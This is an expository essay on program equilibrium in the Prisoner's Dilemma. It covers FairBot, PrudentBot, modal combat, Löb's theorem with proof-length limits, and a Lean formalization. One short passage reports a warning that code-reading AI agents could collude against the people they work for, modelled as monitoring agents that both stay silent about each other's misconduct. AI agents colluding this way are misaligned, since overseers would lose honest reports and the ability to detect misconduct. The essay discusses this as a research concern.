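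How A proved the certificate also matters. Pudlák's short proofs use the theory's own axioms to establish that the lines of a proof are true, so a person who doubts PA's induction axioms has no reason to accept a short PA certificate that depends on them. This person could accept the exhaustive check, which uses only calculation, but even a limit of 1,000 digits would mean checking about 10³⁰¹ strings.

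A consistency proof is most useful when it comes from a peer system whose axioms a doubter can judge separately. Chow's example is Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof for PA from the 1930s. It uses a weak arithmetic with an added principle about descending sequences of certain ordinals, which Chow presents as finite nested lists so that readers can examine the principle directly. This system is neither weaker nor stronger than PA, because each proves things the other cannot. The proof may persuade someone who finds the principle about lists clearer than PA's unrestricted induction. PA cannot prove Gentzen's system consistent in return, unless both are inconsistent.

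## Proving how the other system will act

For two peers, each other's actions often matter more than each other's theorems. If A offers to share its storage with B on condition that B does the same, A only needs to predict what B will do on that occasion. That prediction is much narrower than the claim that B's theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem does not stop A from proving it. Even if one of them reasons from a false axiom, A and B can still prove that they will cooperate.

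### Programs that read each other's code

The standard setting for this question is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by defecting, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their space, but each gains most by using the other's space and keeping their own closed.

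In Tennenholtz's version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's code before it cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*), but now there are others. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1.

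J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues later named it CliqueBot. A program can reconstruct its own text by quining, the programmer's counterpart of the diagonal lemma, even though it cannot simply contain a complete copy of that text. CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Comparing texts can also stabilise much less appealing outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give any payoffs the players could get by choosing independently, at random if they like, provided that no player gets less than the lowest payoff the others could limit them to. In the table above, that lowest payoff is 1. So in one equilibrium, A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time. A gets 1 on average and B gets 2.5, and A cannot do better by changing its program, because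 B's program would respond by defecting.

CliqueBot's other weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Arbital's *Modal combat* notes that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the two defect. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, reports that Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee wrote it in the notation of recursion theory. These two originals would therefore defect against each other. A list of approved source code would help only if the two designers had foreseen each other's programs. Peers built by separate teams need to respond to what an opponent does, however its code is written.

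### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It relies on a proof instead of running X because if X also ran FairBot, neither program would finish. A search through all proofs can also go on forever, so we assume for now that a device tells each program whether the proof it needs exists. Real programs have to limit the length of the proofs they search, and Duclaux and colleagues have formalized versions with such a limit in Lean.

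Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, since each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Barasz and colleagues give a proof that also works when two teams have written their FairBots differently. Let c₁ be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let c₂ be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
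|---|---|---|
| 1 | □c₁ → c₂ | FairBot₂'s code |
| 2 | □c₂ → c₁ | FairBot₁'s code |
| 3 | □(c₁ ∧ c₂) → (□c₁ ∧ □c₂) | a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each |
| 4 | □(c₁ ∧ c₂) → (c₁ ∧ c₂) | from 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | c₁ ∧ c₂ | Löb's theorem, from 4 |

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each program's search succeeds and both do cooperate. If PA is sound, the pair is also a program equilibrium, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector and so no replacement program can get the payoff of 3.

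Many people find this proof unsatisfying. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes a "circle of suspicion" that seems just as coherent: each program defects because there is no proof that the other will cooperate. The two cases differ because both programs search for proofs of cooperation. A matching argument for defection would have to start with "if PA proves that FairBot₁ defects, then FairBot₂ defects". But FairBot₂ defects only if PA has no proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. A proof that FairBot₁ defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

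The same post gives an equivalent definition of FairBot that makes the reasoning easier to follow. Here, a program betrays its opponent if it defects even though PA proves that the opponent cooperates. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will not betray it.

Suppose two fair programs meet, and PA proves that the second cooperates. A cooperating program betrays no one, so PA also proves that the second will not betray the first. The first is fair, so it cooperates. This shows that the first never betrays the second, and PA can prove this too. The second is also fair, so it cooperates, and by the same reasoning so does the first. Löb's theorem is needed only to show that the two definitions are equivalent.

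### Where FairBot relies on soundness

None of this conflicts with the limits on mutual certification. The two-reasoner form of Löb's theorem limits peers to trusting each other only about sentences they can already prove. Here the sentence is "both programs cooperate", and the programs' code ensures that if this sentence is provable, it is true. Neither program proves that the other's theory is consistent, or that any of that theory's other theorems are true.

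The claim that FairBot is unexploitable is different, because it covers all opponents. It means that whenever PA proves that an opponent cooperates with FairBot, the opponent does cooperate. This is reflection for a large class of sentences, and PA cannot prove it, so Levine states the claim under the assumption that PA proves only truths about what the programs do.

PA cannot even prove that FairBot will defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects, though it can prove that two FairBots written in different languages will cooperate. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. The sentence "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. People who trust PA can conclude, by reasoning outside it, that FairBot will defect.

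#### A FairBot with a false axiom

FairBot loses its protection if its theory is consistent but unsound. Let U again be PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and let FairBot-U be the version of FairBot that searches for proofs in U. Its opponent, ContradictionBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves 0=1.

1. PA is consistent, so ContradictionBot defects.
2. U has an axiom saying that PA proves a contradiction, so U proves that ContradictionBot cooperates.
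3. FairBot-U finds this proof and cooperates. It gets 0, and ContradictionBot gets 3.

U is consistent, so a certificate of its consistency would not have prevented this. The failure occurs because, for every sentence, U proves that PA proves it. FairBot-U will therefore cooperate with any opponent whose condition for cooperating is that PA proves a particular sentence, whether or not PA actually proves it.

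Tests against programs that always finish would not reveal the fault. U can reproduce any finished calculation, so its consistency is enough to protect FairBot-U from these opponents. FairBot-U is vulnerable to opponents whose actions depend on an unlimited search, because U can be wrong about what such a search would find.

FairBot-U also cooperates with sound peers. Barasz and colleagues pair it with a FairBot that looks for proofs in PA+1. The two theories contradict each other about whether PA is consistent, but both contain PA, so either program would accept a PA proof that both cooperate. PA can verify this, so, by Löb's theorem, PA proves that they cooperate.

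So when two peers prove that they will cooperate, their proofs are not evidence that either theory is sound. The FairBot that uses PA+1 doesn't need such evidence, because it acts only on its own proofs and its protection depends on the soundness of PA+1, not U. FairBot-U is at risk because it acts on proofs in U.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, though it may look like decency. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is in CooperateBot's position, yet nobody would feel obliged to spread the virus in return for its not mutating.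 Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author, adds in a post announcing the paper that an agent should not make concessions to rocks that happen not to fall on it. If we cared about the other side's welfare, we would have to include that in the payoffs, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The paper's improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X exactly when X passes two checks:

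- *The conduct check:* PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- *The DefectBot check:* PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. If PA is sound, PrudentBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it.

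The DefectBot check has to use PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, but PA+1 can, because Con(PA) is one of its axioms. If both checks used PA, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against copies of itself, since PrudentBot's defection against DefectBot also depends on the absence of a proof.

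PA+1 is not always strong enough for PrudentBot to verify that an opponent defects against DefectBot. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant of FairBot that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This variant is unexploitable if PA is sound, but proving that it defects against DefectBot requires Con(PA+1), which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore defects against it. PrudentBot also defects against a FairBot that differs from the original only in looking for proofs in PA+1. Barasz and colleagues note that a designer can use PA+n, with a much larger n, for the DefectBot check. This lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable.

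To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program of this kind needs some check involving a third program. PrudentBot tests its opponent against DefectBot. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, one reader calls this test "a little hacked", because what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot itself defected. Without a third program, the program's action would depend only on what PA proves about its opponent's action towards it. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program's rule then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so the program must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

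### Working out a match

The provability logic GL makes it possible to calculate quickly how any two modal agents will act against each other, without searching for proofs by hand. A modal agent is a program whose action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions, either towards the agent itself or towards simpler modal agents from a fixed list. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two opponents differently even when PA proves that they always act alike.

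Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y". FairBot (FB) and PrudentBot (PB) then have these formulas, where DB is DefectBot:

- FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
- PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The last part of PrudentBot's formula is the DefectBot check. PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that Con(PA), written ¬□⊥, implies that sentence.

The calculation uses a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At world n, a boxed formula □φ is true if φ is true at every lower world. The calculation finds an agent's action at each world in turn, starting at world 0, until the action stops changing. The agent plays that final action.

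When FairBot plays against FairBot, both programs cooperate at world 0, because it has no lower worlds and so every boxed formula is true there. At world 1, each cooperates because the other cooperates at world 0. The same reasoning applies at every higher world, so they always cooperate.

Against DefectBot, FairBot again cooperates at world 0, where its boxed formula is automatically true. DefectBot defects at world 0, which lies below all the other worlds, so FairBot defects at world 1 and every world above it.

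PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 on. CooperateBot passes the conduct check at every world, so the result depends on the DefectBot check. That check excludes world 0, because ¬□⊥ is false there and true from world 1 on. At world n, an opponent therefore passes if it defects against DefectBot at every world from 1 to n−1. At worlds 0 and 1 there are no worlds to check, so CooperateBot passes. From world 2 on, CooperateBot fails because the check includes world 1, where it cooperates with DefectBot.

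PrudentBot and FairBot always cooperate with each other. FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 on, so it passes PrudentBot's DefectBot check at every world. The rest of the calculation is the same as for two FairBots.

The table gives the action of the program in the first column, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Program | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and up | Weakest theory that proves the outcome |
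|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | PA |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | PA |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | PA |
| PrudentBot | FairBot using PA+1 | C | C | D | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot with both checks in PA | FairBot | C | D | D | PA+1 |

The final column follows from the others. PA proves a match's outcome if that outcome holds at every world, and PA+k proves it if it holds from world k on. World 0 is the case where PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at each higher world one more theory on the ladder is consistent. If PA is sound, all of these theories are consistent, so no single world describes the real situation. The real action is therefore the one the row settles on.

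The worlds also show why FairBot-U can be exploited. U proves that an opponent cooperates if the opponent cooperates at world 0, regardless of what it does at higher worlds. ContradictionBot's formula is □⊥, so it cooperates at world 0 and defects at every world above. The version of PrudentBot with both checks in PA does the same against FairBot-U, and so exploits it too.

Every row eventually stops changing. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* explains that a boxed formula can change its value only once as the world number rises. It is true at world 0, and once its content fails at some world, it is false at all higher ones. A modal agent's formula combines finitely many boxed formulas, so the agent's action can change only finitely many times. Each row can also be filled in only one way, because the action at each world depends only on lower worlds. When two FairBots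 play each other, the outcome therefore can't be left undecided between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that calculates the outcomes of these matches, and used it with their co-authors to check the examples in their paper. *A primer on provability logic* states that deciding whether a formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete, so the computation needed can grow steeply for long formulas, but the formulas for agents like PrudentBot are short.

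### Why no program is best

The table shows that PrudentBot does not dominate FairBot, contrary to what Arbital states. Against a FairBot that uses PA+1, the original FairBot gets 2 because both programs cooperate, while PrudentBot gets 1 because both defect. No program can get the highest possible payoff from every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

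Restricting the competition to modal agents does not solve the problem. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles.

An opponent can reward behaviour that is a mistake against another opponent. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets TrollBot's cooperation, but a program that sensibly defects against DefectBot does not. More generally, if two modal agents act differently towards some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

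Modal agents also cannot tell some opponents apart even when the best responses to them differ. JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*, so its actions always match FairBot's, and every modal agent has to treat the two alike. A program that recognises FairBot's text could cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot. JustBot would still cooperate, because its decision depends only on how the program treats FairBot.

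The remaining obstacle is that some opponents reveal their willingness to cooperate too late. WaitFairBot comes in versions numbered by K. It defects at every world up to and including K. At each higher world, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every world from K to the one just below. For any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, some K is large enough for that defection to have settled. WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot up to world K, so the agent defects there. WaitFairBot's condition then fails at every higher world, and the two never reach mutual cooperation. If the agent is designed to wait longer, a larger K produces the same result.

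These obstacles do not rule out a weaker but useful sense of "best", which Barasz and colleagues left as an open problem. They argue that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents it might meet in practice, since nobody would expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. A later commenter on the Arbital page doubts that a deeply useful standard exists, and reports having turned to logical inductors, systems that assign probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved or refuted.

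In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that for any finite set of modal agents, some modal agent beats them all in this game. At each world, the winning agent plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's action at the world below, so it always wins once the opponent's action has settled. The game therefore has no equilibrium among modal agents, even if the players choose their agents at random, but it does have one among agents that can randomise their actions.

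Games with several good outcomes pose another difficulty, because two players dividing a prize may both prefer any agreement to none but disagree about which one to choose. Barasz and colleagues point out that programs like FairBot turn such a game into a bargaining problem but do not help solve it.

### What the results say about real choices

Some readers accept the proofs but doubt that we can learn much from them about how people or real systems would choose. Suppose a cautious partner says, "I'll cooperate if I know that you will; otherwise I'll defect," and a lenient one says, "I'll defect if I know that you will; otherwise I'll cooperate." Most people would rather deal with the lenient partner, and would expect two lenient people to cooperate more readily than two cautious ones.

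If "know" means "have a proof in PA", the opposite happens. The cautious partner is FairBot, and two FairBots cooperate. LenientBot is a program that defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects. The table of lines for two FairBots also works for two LenientBots, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so both defect by Löb's theorem. LenientBot can also be exploited, even if PA is sound. ContradictionBot defects against it, but PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency, so LenientBot cooperates.

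The objection is right about people. Someone who says "if I know" doesn't mean "if a formal proof exists" and doesn't search through every proof before acting, so the theorem doesn't show that two cautious people will cooperate. But it does apply to software that acts on proofs. The designers of such software have to choose what it does when it finds no proof, and the option that sounds friendlier leads two copies to defect against each other. Defining fairness in terms of betrayal also weakens the complaint that the cooperation proof has nothing to do with ordinary reasoning, since a person could follow the resulting argument step by step.

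Barasz and colleagues answer the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with "In a word, no, not yet." Their programs receive each other's source code with perfect reliability, and even versions with limited proof searches might need impossibly long computations. Governments and companies may resemble the programs more than individual people do, but Barasz and colleagues do not think the results apply straightforwardly to them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes programs that run their opponents' code as more practical than those that search for proofs.

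Cooperation between two programs can also harm everyone else. Levine warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that are supposed to report each other's misconduct. Each is tempted to report the other, and they cooperate by both staying silent.

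## Choosing a limit on proof length

FairBot's search can go on forever, but a program on a real computer has to stop and act on what it has found. Its designer therefore has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and the limit affects whether two peers cooperate and how much each can establish about the other.

### DupocBot and CupodBot

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies two programs that search for proofs of at most k characters. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this limit. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is LenientBot with the same limit. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates.

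The limit alone can decide the outcome. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

A limit that is too low does less harm to DupocBot. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, whatever the limit, so the only risk is that it misses chances to cooperate. For example, it defects against a partner whose code is too tangled to analyse within k characters, even if that partner would have cooperated.

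In the hard case, DupocBot(k) plays against its own copy, and both programs cooperate once k is large enough. This may be surprising, because a proof of cooperation seems to have to describe a proof about a proof, and so on, until it exceeds any limit. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and both programs would defect.

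### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem that Critch (2016) developed for reasoners with limited resources. Let S be the proof system, and let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in S of length at most k. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable, increasing function that grows faster than log k. Suppose S proves this for every k above some starting point:

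□_f(k) p[k] → p[k]

Then there is a threshold k₂ such that S proves p[k] for every k above k₂. S must prove the premise for all these values of k in a single proof, because separate proofs for each k might grow too fast.

Critch and colleagues assume four things about S:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations.
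- If a sentence has a proof of length n, S can prove that such a proof exists, using at most a fixed multiple of n symbols.

The last assumption is D3, the condition that A ⊢ □φ → □□φ, with a price attached.

For two copies of DupocBot(k), let c[k] be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". Let h(k) be a much smaller limit than k, such as (log k)². A version of the diagonal lemma gives a statement ψ[k] for which S proves

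ψ[k] ↔ (□_h(k) ψ[k] → c[k]).

S can then reason as follows, for all sufficiently large k at once.

1. Suppose ψ[k] has a proof of length at most h(k).
2. By the last assumption, S can prove that this proof exists, in at most a fixed multiple of h(k) symbols.
3. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of c[k], because ψ[k] implies c[k] once ψ[k] has a short enough proof. The joined proof is still far shorter than k.
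4. DupocBot(k) checks every proof up to length k, so it finds this one and cooperates. Therefore c[k] is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if ψ[k] has a proof of length at most h(k), then c[k] is true. By the equivalence above, this is ψ[k] itself. S therefore has one general proof of ψ[k] for all large k, of some fixed length N.
6. To get ψ[k] for a particular k, S only has to insert that number into the general proof, which adds a multiple of log k symbols. The total is less than (log k)² when k is large, so ψ[k] does have a proof of length at most h(k).
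7. By steps 1 to 4, c[k] is true.

The proof avoids a regress by referring to itself through ψ[k] instead of describing an endless series of other proofs. The proof is also short. Once S has the general proof, making the limit a thousand times larger adds only the symbols needed to write the longer number.

The same theorem implies that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when k is large, as two LenientBots do. Critch (2019) also proves in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* that programs can cooperate without having identical code. Roughly, DupocBot cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

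### How large the limit has to be

Nobody has calculated the threshold for a standard proof system. Levine lists this as an open problem and asks the more general question of how many symbols S's shortest proof of P needs if S has a k-symbol proof of □P → P. A designer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to set the limit. As a small first experiment, Levine suggests running limited proof searches in a weak system for two particular programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

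For a specific proof system, Levine proposes establishing the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, then using "the repaired cooperation argument" to find the threshold, but does not say what the repair was. "Internal domination" presumably means that S can prove that f(k) outgrows the proofs the argument needs. Critch and colleagues require only that f(k) does outgrow them, so their version of the theorem can fail.

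To see how, let p[k] be "no number up to k codes a contradiction in S". Let f(k) be k if p[k] is true, and log log k if it is false. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k, so it grows fast enough. S can also prove the theorem's premise. If p[k] were false, the limit would be log log k, too short even to write out p[k], so no proof of p[k] would fit. The theorem would then let S prove p[k] for all large k, and so prove its own consistency. DupocBot avoids this problem because its f(k) is k, and S can prove that k outgrows any power of log k.

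Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, had a different worry, that the threshold might not be an ordinary number. The axioms of PA also hold in nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and no real program could search that far. But the theorem is a claim about S, made from outside S, that an ordinary number k₂ exists, and the proofs that DupocBot checks are ordinary finite strings. Duclaux and colleagues state the threshold as an ordinary natural number, and Lean has checked their proof. The remaining practical worry is that an ordinary number can still be far too large for any computer.

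Their proof does not help much with this. They replaced the fourth assumption above with a theorem about their own proof system, but with a weaker bound. If a sentence has a proof of length n, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using a number of symbols that grows at most like n¹⁶. If all the constants were 1 and h(k) were (log₂ k)², the proof in step 2 could have (log₂ k)³² symbols, which stays below k only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. With a linear bound, the threshold would be 16. Neither figure is an estimate of the real threshold, but the gap between them shows how much it depends on the number of symbols the system needs to check a proof.

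Setting k very high requires a lot of computation if the program tries strings in alphabetical order, because the number of strings grows exponentially with k. The theorem doesn't depend on the order, however. Critch and colleagues point out that two copies of DupocBot finish in a fraction of a second if they try the known proof of cooperation first. They conjecture that a version with a good search method could run on an ordinary computer. A better search method helps only when a proof exists. Against DefectBot, DupocBot has to rule out every string up to its limit before it defects, so a high limit adds the most computation when the opponent is uncooperative.

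### A machine-checked version

Duclaux and colleagues made the theory concrete by formalizing one proof system, S, in Lean. S consists of PA, two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom about those symbols. The team measured a proof's length in symbols.

The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Its largest part, 96,000 lines, proves that S can verify its own proofs within the polynomial bound described above. AI agents wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean checks every step, so readers do not have to trust those agents. They still have to trust the logic library the project builds on and check that ten basic definitions mean what they should, because Lean would also accept a proof of the wrong statement.

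The work exposed a mistake that careful readers had missed. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In answer to a question they mark as easy, they say that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate when they play each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, when the limit on proof length, k, is large.

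In formal logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" means the same as "I defect or my opponent defects". If there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, a few more lines turn it into a proof of the "or" sentence, so DIMCID finds that proof and defects. By Löb's theorem with a length limit, DIMCID therefore defects whatever its opponent does.

A similar program, CIMCIC, avoids this fault. It cooperates if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove this conditional, because its first half would be false, and CIMCIC would then cooperate. A sound system therefore has no short proof that CIMCIC defects. CIMCIC is unexploitable, and when k is large it cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself. Designers who put a conditional into a proof search should check what happens when the conditional's first half is false.

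### DupocBot against CupodBot

Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so symmetry suggests that the two programs take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot can't be the cooperator, since CupodBot would then exploit it. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when k is large, but they saw a gap in the symmetry argument. Both programs use the same proof checker, and exchanging the actions in their code does not exchange them inside the checker, so a proof about cooperating might have no equally short counterpart about defecting.

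Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building the symmetry into S. Its extra axiom states that one action symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without stating which is which. S includes this axiom in both orders, and PA's axioms contain neither symbol, so swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

Sentences in S refer to programs by code numbers, and exchanging the action symbols doesn't change an ordinary number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a name that contains the action symbols where necessary, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. DupocBot's search against CupodBot then succeeds exactly when CupodBot's search against DupocBot does. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects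 and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table used earlier, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. The proof depends on the symmetry of S, so it does not automatically carry over to a system that always writes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1.

### Certifying that a search failed

DupocBot defects in that match, and CupodBot would have defected too if it had found a proof of this. So for every k, the shortest proof in S that DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) has more than k symbols, but the proof that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy needs only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log k. The cooperation proof can be short because finding it makes DupocBot cooperate, whereas a proof of defection has to show that DupocBot's search failed, which means ruling out every proof that the search could have found.

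Duclaux and colleagues use the program AntiBot to show that no general method can always certify that a proof search has failed within the search's own limit. AntiBot(k) looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects.

1. If AntiBot found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. S is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot defects.
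2. Suppose that for every failed search with limit k, S could prove in at most k symbols what the program does as a result.
3. S could then prove in at most k symbols that AntiBot defects.
4. AntiBot would find this proof and cooperate, which contradicts step 1.

"AntiBot defects" has the same role here as δ(n), the sentence which states that it has no short proof, had in the lower bound on proofs of limited consistency.

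#### CupodTrollBot

AntiBot is an artificial example, but the same difficulty arises with a program that is easy to understand. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise it cooperates. DupocBot's code is different from CupodBot's, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot.

DupocBot(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. It can easily prove that its own code differs from CupodBot's. But to conclude that CupodTrollBot's search fails, it also has to rule out that S proves the false claim that the two codes are identical. If S had a proof of a contradiction a little shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of that claim, and CupodTrollBot would find the proof and defect.

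A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates therefore contains most of a proof that S is consistent up to almost the same length. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot's proof fits within k symbols, S can prove Con_S(n) for an n slightly below k, using slightly more than k symbols. The shortest such proof is known to have at least n^ε symbols and at most a number polynomial in n, which leaves open whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues knew of no answer as of November 2026.

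#### The cases this leaves open

The Lean project covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with its own copy. It determines the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on whether the necessary certificates fit within the limit, and the project proves what happens in each case.

The version of PrudentBot in the same work uses one limit k for both of its checks, and it also depends on the answer. If the opponent searches for proofs, the DefectBot check usually requires proving that the opponent's search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot could rely on PA+1 for this. In the table, the first letter is the action of the program in the first column, and every result is for large k.

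| Program | Opponent | If the certificate does not fit | If it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | DupocBot | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | CupodBot | D, C | D, D |

So it is unknown whether two copies of this PrudentBot cooperate, although two copies of the unlimited version do. The outcome of CupodBot's match with CIMCIC is also unknown, and it depends on two certificates. Both programs may cooperate, both may defect, or CupodBot may cooperate while CIMCIC defects.

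Duclaux and colleagues also tested how much the open cases affect a population. They simulated populations of eight programs that can read all of one another's code, in which higher-scoring programs became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation if the certificates do not fit, and 95.9% did if they fit. The open cases therefore made little difference for these eight programs, which did not include PrudentBot.

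A designer may be able to avoid the question by using different limits. If DupocBot's limit is a sufficiently high power of CupodTrollBot's, the polynomial-length consistency proofs that Pudlák found should fit within it, and DupocBot can then cooperate. Two peers can't both have the longer limit, but each can use two limits. A PrudentBot could have a short limit for its conduct check and a much longer one for its DefectBot check. Each copy would use its long search to certify that the other's short search fails against DefectBot. This resembles two copies of PA+1 that rely only on each other's results from PA, with the longer limit in place of the stronger theory, but it requires a second search through much longer proofs.

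## Using probabilities or simulation in place of proof

DupocBot defects whenever it finds no proof of cooperation, even if its opponent is almost sure to cooperate. Levine points out that, before any proof is available, an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence in what that program will do. A more direct alternative is to run the other program and see what it does.

### Beliefs that describe themselves almost exactly

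Löb's theorem concerns reasoners that either prove a sentence or don't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The difference comes from self-reference. A sentence that denies its own truth can be neither true nor false, which is why arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate. Sentences about their own probability cause less trouble because they can be assigned values between 0 and 1.

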